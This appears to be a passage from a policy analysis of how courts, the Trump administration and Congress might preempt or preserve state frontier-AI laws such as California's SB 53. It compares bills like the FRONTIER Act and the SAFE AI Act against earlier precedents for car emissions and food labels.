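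Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, while the trade secret and vagueness claims threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief on California's side, expects the state to win. Even a broad ruling against California would bind only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, so judges in New York and Illinois could decide differently.

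A climate case that the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November gives a better idea of which parts of SB 53 are at risk. Business groups had challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes how the judges divided these duties:

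- A company probably does have to report emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys. The judges treated these reports as factual commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the rule probably passes.
- A company probably does not have to report emissions by its suppliers and customers, because these concern other people's conduct. Here the judges applied strict scrutiny.
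- SB 261 probably fails altogether, also under strict scrutiny.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 261 made companies predict uncertain matters such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their business. The judges saw this as compelling companies to express opinions on a politically contested subject, in a format the state had prescribed.

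Much of SB 53 resembles the emissions reports that survived, because it requires companies to report facts about their own operations, such as a model's release date, the theft of its weights and the involvement of outside evaluators. The summaries of catastrophic risk are closer to SB 261, since a developer has to say how likely its model is to contribute to something that has never happened, and people disagree bitterly about that. The safety framework falls between the two, because the company describes what it does but must also say when a model's abilities become dangerous.

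California could answer that a developer only has to report an assessment of its own product, in its own words, and is free to conclude that the risk is negligible. A buyer also has a more direct interest in whether a model is safe than an investor has in a supplier's emissions.

A lack of evidence may be a bigger problem for California. The judges who upheld the emissions reports relied on studies that found mandatory reporting had cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8%. California has no comparable studies of safety frameworks and is unlikely to get them soon, because every state's law covers the same few developers. The judges also held that California could have cut emissions by regulating them directly instead of requiring SB 261's reports. The AI equivalent would be binding safety standards, which would burden speech less but affect people in other states far more. A state that replaced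 disclosure rules with such standards to avoid First Amendment problems would therefore face problems under the Commerce Clause.

Both climate rulings are preliminary. The judges decided only what the challengers were likely to prove, and one of the three partly dissented. WilmerHale expects further appeals.

A court can rule on SB 53 only if someone sues. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed laws of this kind, so they would look inconsistent if they challenged one. xAI, which has already sued over three other state AI laws, is the more obvious plaintiff.

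### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funding from BEAD, a federal program that pays for internet connections in poorly served places. States can spend non-deployment funding on purposes other than building networks.

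An executive order instructs federal officials and does not displace state law. Under the Constitution, state law is displaced by the Constitution itself, federal statutes, treaties, and regulations that Congress has authorized an agency to make. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

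The objection is sound, but the order can still burden states. The Justice Department needs no new statute to argue that a state law violates the Constitution, and the state has to pay lawyers to defend the law. Withholding broadband money is more open to challenge, since Congress controls federal spending and a state could argue that Congress never attached this condition. A governor who needs the money might still prefer to avoid a legal fight.

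The order also told the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws by 11 March 2026. The department had not published a list by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

### The suits against Colorado

The administration's first lawsuit challenged Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Few other states copied the act. xAI had sued over it on 9 April 2026, less than three months before it was due to take effect. The company said the act would force it to change its Grok model to reflect the state's views on diversity, as Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) reported. It claimed that the act compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado in violation of the Commerce Clause, was too vague to follow, and denied equal protection of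 the law.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had taken part in a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). It made only the equal protection claim. The act held companies responsible for unintentional differences in how their systems treated racial and other groups, and the department argued that a company could avoid these differences only by deliberately treating people according to race or sex. It also argued that the act allowed discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity.

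The department's complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states, although the executive order had named the Commerce Clause as a ground for suing. One likely reason is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case about race or sex once the attorney general certifies that the case matters to the general public. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, reported that the judge let the department join the case the same day.

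Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it. The court never had to rule, because on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many of the original act's safety and testing requirements.

The lawsuit doesn't fully explain why the act was weakened, because Polis and the attorney general had both criticized the original version and legislators had been trying to amend it for some time. But the federal government got a weaker law without having to win its argument in court, and other states still don't know whether a judge would have accepted that argument.

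In August the department also filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The equal protection claim against Colorado would not work against the frontier laws, because they do not tell developers how to treat different groups of people. To challenge SB 53, the department would probably have to rely on the Commerce Clause or the First Amendment.

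### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

The executive order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which it enforces, overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, state laws such as Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

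Under the doctrine of implied preemption, a federal statute can override a state law without saying so if nobody can obey both, or if the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. The federal ban on deception would probably override a state law that required companies to lie to their customers. The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that a state does something similar when it makes a company reduce bias in a model's output. This would be hard to show, since a lender that changes how its software scores applicants has not necessarily deceived anyone.

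EPIC told the commission in July that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. More precisely, any preemption here would have to come from the statute Congress passed, and a policy statement only gives the commission's opinion of what that statute means. Judges may find that opinion persuasive, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

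Colorado had already replaced the act named in the proposal by the time the commission voted (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Even if judges accepted the commission's whole theory, it would not reach SB 53, because a developer can comply with that law without changing any of its model's answers. SB 53 also penalizes large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, much as the federal ban penalizes deception.

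## Ways Congress could divide authority with the states

Courts and federal agencies will probably leave most of SB 53 in force. Congress could preempt it with one sentence in a statute, and members have been drafting such provisions since 2025. The drafts differ in which state laws they would preempt, for how long, and whether they would impose federal duties instead.

### What Congress did about earlier technologies

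Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed about a century of decisions about overriding state laws, from aviation to food labels. Congress usually overrode them because conflicting rules were splitting a national industry, because one unusual state was in effect setting policy for everyone, or because the subject needed experts whom the federal government could recruit more easily. Congress rarely took a whole policy area away from the states, and it typically replaced the state rules it removed with a federal one. Airlines are a partial exception. In 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services, so that states could not restore the controls it was removing.

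Congress also has a legal reason to replace the state laws it preempts with federal ones. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states not to legislate. A valid preemption law has to regulate private companies or people, not just state governments.

#### Two standards for cars

California set the country's first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers had opposed the limits, and once they lost, they argued that California was a special case and that no other state needed to follow it. Then New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, and the carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state limits in 1967, but a state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966 could ask for a waiver. California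 was the only state that qualified.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could manage two standards but not more. Congress kept the number at two when it loosened the arrangement in 1977. Since then other states have been free to adopt California's standards but not to write a third set, so only California can experiment.

The Environmental Protection Agency rules on each waiver request. The statute lets California determine whether its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The agency can reject that judgment only if it is arbitrary, though it can also refuse a waiver on a few other grounds. Even so, the agency withdrew a waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, and Congress revoked three more in 2025. Carmakers design models years in advance, so they have had to plan for a second standard that can be withdrawn or restored when the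 party in power changes.

#### Vermont's food label

In 2014 Vermont, which has about 0.2% of the country's people, passed a law requiring food companies to label genetically modified products. It took effect in July 2016. Less than a month later, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state labels and replaced them with a much weaker national standard.

Vermont was a small state, but others might follow its law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect once enough other states acted, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Most experts also agreed that such food posed no additional risk, so opponents could argue that the label would mislead shoppers.

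Fu and Phillips-Robins infer from the Vermont case that overriding one state makes sense when its rule is unusual, substantively flawed and likely to become the national standard. SB 53 meets only the last condition. It is not unusual, because New York and Illinois have enacted most of the same text. There is also no expert consensus that safety frameworks, which Congress's own bills copy, are useless or misleading.

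The Vermont case also weakens the argument that Congress must act before a state does something extreme, since Congress can respond within weeks when it wants to. But in 2016 the food industry was united and there was a bipartisan majority in Congress. Congress has tried for more than a year to pass a law on frontier AI and has not succeeded, so a quick correction is far from certain.

### A ban and a test of "undue burdens"

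The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have broken with this record. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while exempting laws that make AI easier to develop or use. This language covers far more than frontier models, including software that ranks job applicants. Supporters cut the term to five years to seek a compromise, but the Senate removed the provision. California had not yet enacted SB 53, so the moratorium would have prevented the first state trial of frontier rules.

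The White House published its own framework in March 2026, as recommendations to Congress. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House asked Congress for a minimally burdensome national standard that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws against fraud and to protect children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over how their own police and schools use AI.

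The ban on state regulation of development would probably preempt the three frontier laws, whatever their burden. For other laws, someone would have to decide whether the burden is undue. Two officials might agree that a law costs a developer $6 million but disagree about whether that is undue, because only one of them thinks the law prevents disasters.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined federal duties with a three-year ban on some state AI laws. During that period, states could not establish, continue or enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. They could keep laws of general application and laws on what happens after a company deploys a model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over laws that affect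 both development and deployment, such as a rule on chatbots that a company can satisfy only by changing how it trains them.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into those that the draft would "federalize", preempt and preserve. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as federalized, and only two other California laws as preempted: one on summaries of training data and part of one on watermarks in AI-generated images, audio and video. In both categories, the state's own rule would stop operating. The draft has federal versions of the frontier rules, which state attorneys general could help enforce, but nothing comparable for the training-data law, so startups and open-source developers would no longer have to publish those summaries.

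The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows. The $100 million is twenty-five times the $4 million budget imagined earlier for New York's office.

Trahan's office defends the three-year limit, or sunset, as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject. The limit would also give companies a reason to help make the federal system work, since states would recover their powers if Congress let the ban lapse. But the ban would cover the years when state experiments should start to produce results. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, it would have blocked state rules until the end of 2029, and Illinois's audits are due to start in 2028. In Callander and Harstad's model, it is better for states to experiment first and for the central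 government to choose one policy afterward.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the ban. A national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", he said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, recommended rejecting the draft as written but called a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

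### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's safety provisions into a bill in July. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of consultation and won the endorsement of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill aims to set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of rules.

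#### Federal duties stricter than the state ones

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts companies by AI spending as well as revenue. A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A *very large* one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The *large* category would include a young company that has spent billions on AI but earns only $200 million a year. The state laws exempt such a company from their heavier duties.

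On paper, the bill is stricter than any of the three state laws in most respects:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies would no longer decide alone what to promise.
- Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large ones would also need a licensed organization to judge, on a continuing basis, whether their precautions are adequate.
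- Loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody got hurt.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A company that left a required framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

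The incident definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not. Even before the attack, the June draft had dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The attack prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, to seek new language on how companies contain the models they test, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

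The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

#### Does "new" spare the existing state laws?

Under Section 9 of the bill, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "new", which has at least three plausible meanings.

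| Meaning of "new" | SB 53's reporting rules | Illinois's audits, due in 2028 | A later California amendment that widens reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal law | Stay | Probably stay, since Illinois enacted them in 2026 | Barred |
| Going beyond the federal duties | Stay only where they ask no more than the federal rules | Stay only if they ask no more than the federal audit | Barred if it goes further than the federal rules |
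| Created by the state law itself | Go | Go | Barred |

The change in wording between the drafts gives the first meaning some support. The June draft would have stopped states from continuing their laws in effect, and the July bill dropped those words and added "new". A judge could conclude that the sponsors meant to leave existing laws alone.

Other evidence favors the third meaning. People naturally describe SB 53 as imposing new obligations, meaning ones developers did not have before. A ban on both adopting and enforcing such laws fits that use. The bill gives no cutoff date, whereas in 1967 Congress named the exact day by which a state must have acted to qualify for an emissions waiver. Most plainly, the sponsors' own explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

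The safest conclusion is that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. Nothing in the text clearly protects them, and the sponsors evidently did not intend to protect them, though a summary is not law and some judges give such documents little weight. If the sponsors later decide to protect existing laws, a cutoff date would be clearer than the word "new."

Sparing existing state laws would preserve them only as they stood on the day Congress acted. California could keep its present definition of a critical safety incident but could not widen it to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York's office could not use its power to add reporting duties. The states could continue their experiments but could not act on what they learned. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no sunset.

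#### What section 9 would leave to the states

The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI rests mainly on such laws, so it could probably continue. States could also keep protecting minors, regulating businesses that use AI, and setting terms for what their own agencies buy. Whistleblower laws also fall outside the three areas, because those areas concern what a developer discloses, not what its employees report.

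The list of barred subjects covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, the rules that least affect people in other states. It omits state orders to shut down a model, bans on releasing one, and safety standards that a state writes itself. The bill bars a state from requiring its approval before a release, but a flat prohibition on unreasonably dangerous models is neither an audit nor a disclosure requirement. Section 8, which creates the federal emergency power, describes it as the exclusive means for federal officials to act on imminent risk, but that limit does not apply to states.

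A court might still strike down a state shutdown order under the Commerce Clause or because it interfered with the federal system. But section 9 as written would preempt the mild state rules and leave the drastic ones to litigation. A sponsor who wants the federal government to decide whether a model may run should put release and shutdown rules first on the list of preempted rules.

Section 9 also covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. Suppose a company distills a large model into a cheap one that can still help someone design a pathogen. If the training took less than 10^26 operations, federal law would not require a safety framework, and a state could not require the company to publish one about catastrophic risk. For such models, the section would work like the 2025 moratorium in these three areas. Michigan's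 pending bill, which would cover some cheaper models, would conflict with it.

The Under Secretary could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising the threshold makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed it. It would not help if smaller models become as dangerous as today's largest ones, a possibility Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047.

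Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework. If the section displaced SB 53, California's duty could lapse as much as a year before the federal one began. Companies would probably leave their published frameworks online, but during that gap no law would penalize them for breaking their promises.

### Bills that set a floor

Opponents of the ban want federal minimums that states may exceed. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders, who were then working on their own framework. The groups asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and "a strong floor" that preserves states' right to add further rules. They urged the Senate not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Public Knowledge signed the letter, although it had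 endorsed the FRONTIER Act two months earlier.

The phrase about weaker standards doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well, since most of its duties are stricter than the states'. The better argument for a floor is that Congress might pass a strong law in 2027 and a later administration might enforce it weakly, after the states had lost the power to make up the difference. A floor protects against that, but it also lets states add rules that turn out to be foolish.

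On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the legislative text. That month, Trahan also released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that would make its federal duties a floor.

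#### Who decides that a state rule is stricter

A federal floor can take two forms that raise different questions. Under a plain minimum, any additional state duty stands unless a company cannot obey both laws. Judges routinely decide whether a company can obey both, and the question is easy for reporting deadlines because a report that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

Congress could instead preserve only state laws that are more protective than the federal law, but someone would have to compare them, which is often hard. Suppose federal law requires a confidential report within 15 days, while a state requires a public one within 72 hours. The state's rule would inform more people sooner, but it might reveal a security flaw before the company has fixed it. Or suppose federal law requires a yearly audit, while a state instead puts an inspector in the company's offices.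 Reasonable experts could disagree about which rule protects people better.

Congress could leave that comparison to judges, who could reach different answers in different parts of the country. It could give the decision to the Commerce Department, which would have the technical staff but would answer to a president who might dislike state regulation. Or it could copy the emissions statute, let the state judge its own law, and allow a federal agency to overrule the state only if its reasoning was arbitrary. The car waivers show that even this arrangement does not protect a state from a hostile administration. A plain minimum avoids most of the problem and is easier to administer.

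State officials already make a similar judgment when they decide whether to accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own. If they accepted such rules readily, a federal floor would create less duplicate paperwork than its critics expect.

### Five designs compared

The table uses the figures from the earlier invented example, in which the first law costs a developer $5 million and each near-copy adds $0.5 million. The federal law counts as the first.

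| Design | What states could still learn | Fragmentation | Would it end one state's national reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Nothing from new rules on the subjects it covers | $5 million, because only one law applies | Yes, on those subjects |
| Ceiling with a sunset | Nothing until the ban ends | $5 million at first, then the same as a floor | Only until the ban ends |
| Floor | How rules stricter than the minimum work | $6.5 million with today's three state laws, $10 million with ten | No |
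| Waiver for one state | How one state's stricter rule works | $5.5 million | No, it would reserve that reach for one state |
| State enforcement of a federal rule | How different officials apply the same text | $5 million, plus the cost of differing interpretations | It ends the state's power to write the rule, but one lawsuit can still change what a company does everywhere |

On these figures, replacing a federal floor with a ceiling would save each developer $1.5 million a year with laws in three states, and $5 million with laws in ten. Both sums are small for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so paperwork alone does not justify a ceiling. Real conflicts between state rules would justify one, and Congress could address those by barring states from regulating how companies train models while leaving state disclosure rules in place.

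A federal ceiling would also prevent less learning than the phrase "laboratories of democracy" suggests. The state laws leave researchers no unregulated developers for comparison, and a federal agency could learn from its own rule whether a definition works or whether audits find broken promises. The most learning would be lost if the agency stopped checking how its rule worked, or if the rule left out something that no state could then add.

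The waiver worked for cars because a factory can build one version for California and another for everyone else. A waiver that let California control how developers train models would impose California's rule on the whole country, and other states could not respond with their own rules. A waiver limited to documents and audits would avoid that problem, but a federal minimum standard would achieve the same thing and let Illinois keep its audits.

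State enforcement deserves more attention than it gets in the debate over ceilings and floors, because it is compatible with either. For food labels, Congress let states enforce the national rules but not change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers file and could sue for penalties. That would give officials in Texas or Ohio far more information than they have today. A president who lost interest in the law also could not stop states from enforcing it. If a California lawsuit changed a model that Texans use, they would at least have been represented in the Congress that wrote the rule.

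The drawback is that the fifty state attorneys general could interpret "material modification" differently until courts settled its meaning, and an ambitious one might sue over trivial mistakes. The bill reduces this risk by having the Under Secretary define the term by regulation, which would bind everyone.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has six original sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no further action listed by early September. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month. On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer pressed House leaders to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

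In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will choose the committee leaders who decide which version gets a hearing. That helps the floor bills, but support does not strictly follow party lines. Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote two versions of a ban, and Maloy, a Republican, supports a floor. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who signed the 2025 order against state AI laws, could veto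 a floor. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Companies' interests also make a floor harder to pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule and will accept the federal rule to escape the state ones. A ceiling offers developers that trade, but a floor adds a federal law to the state ones, so its sponsors have to win without much help from the industry or offer it something else, such as a single incident form that every state must accept. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.
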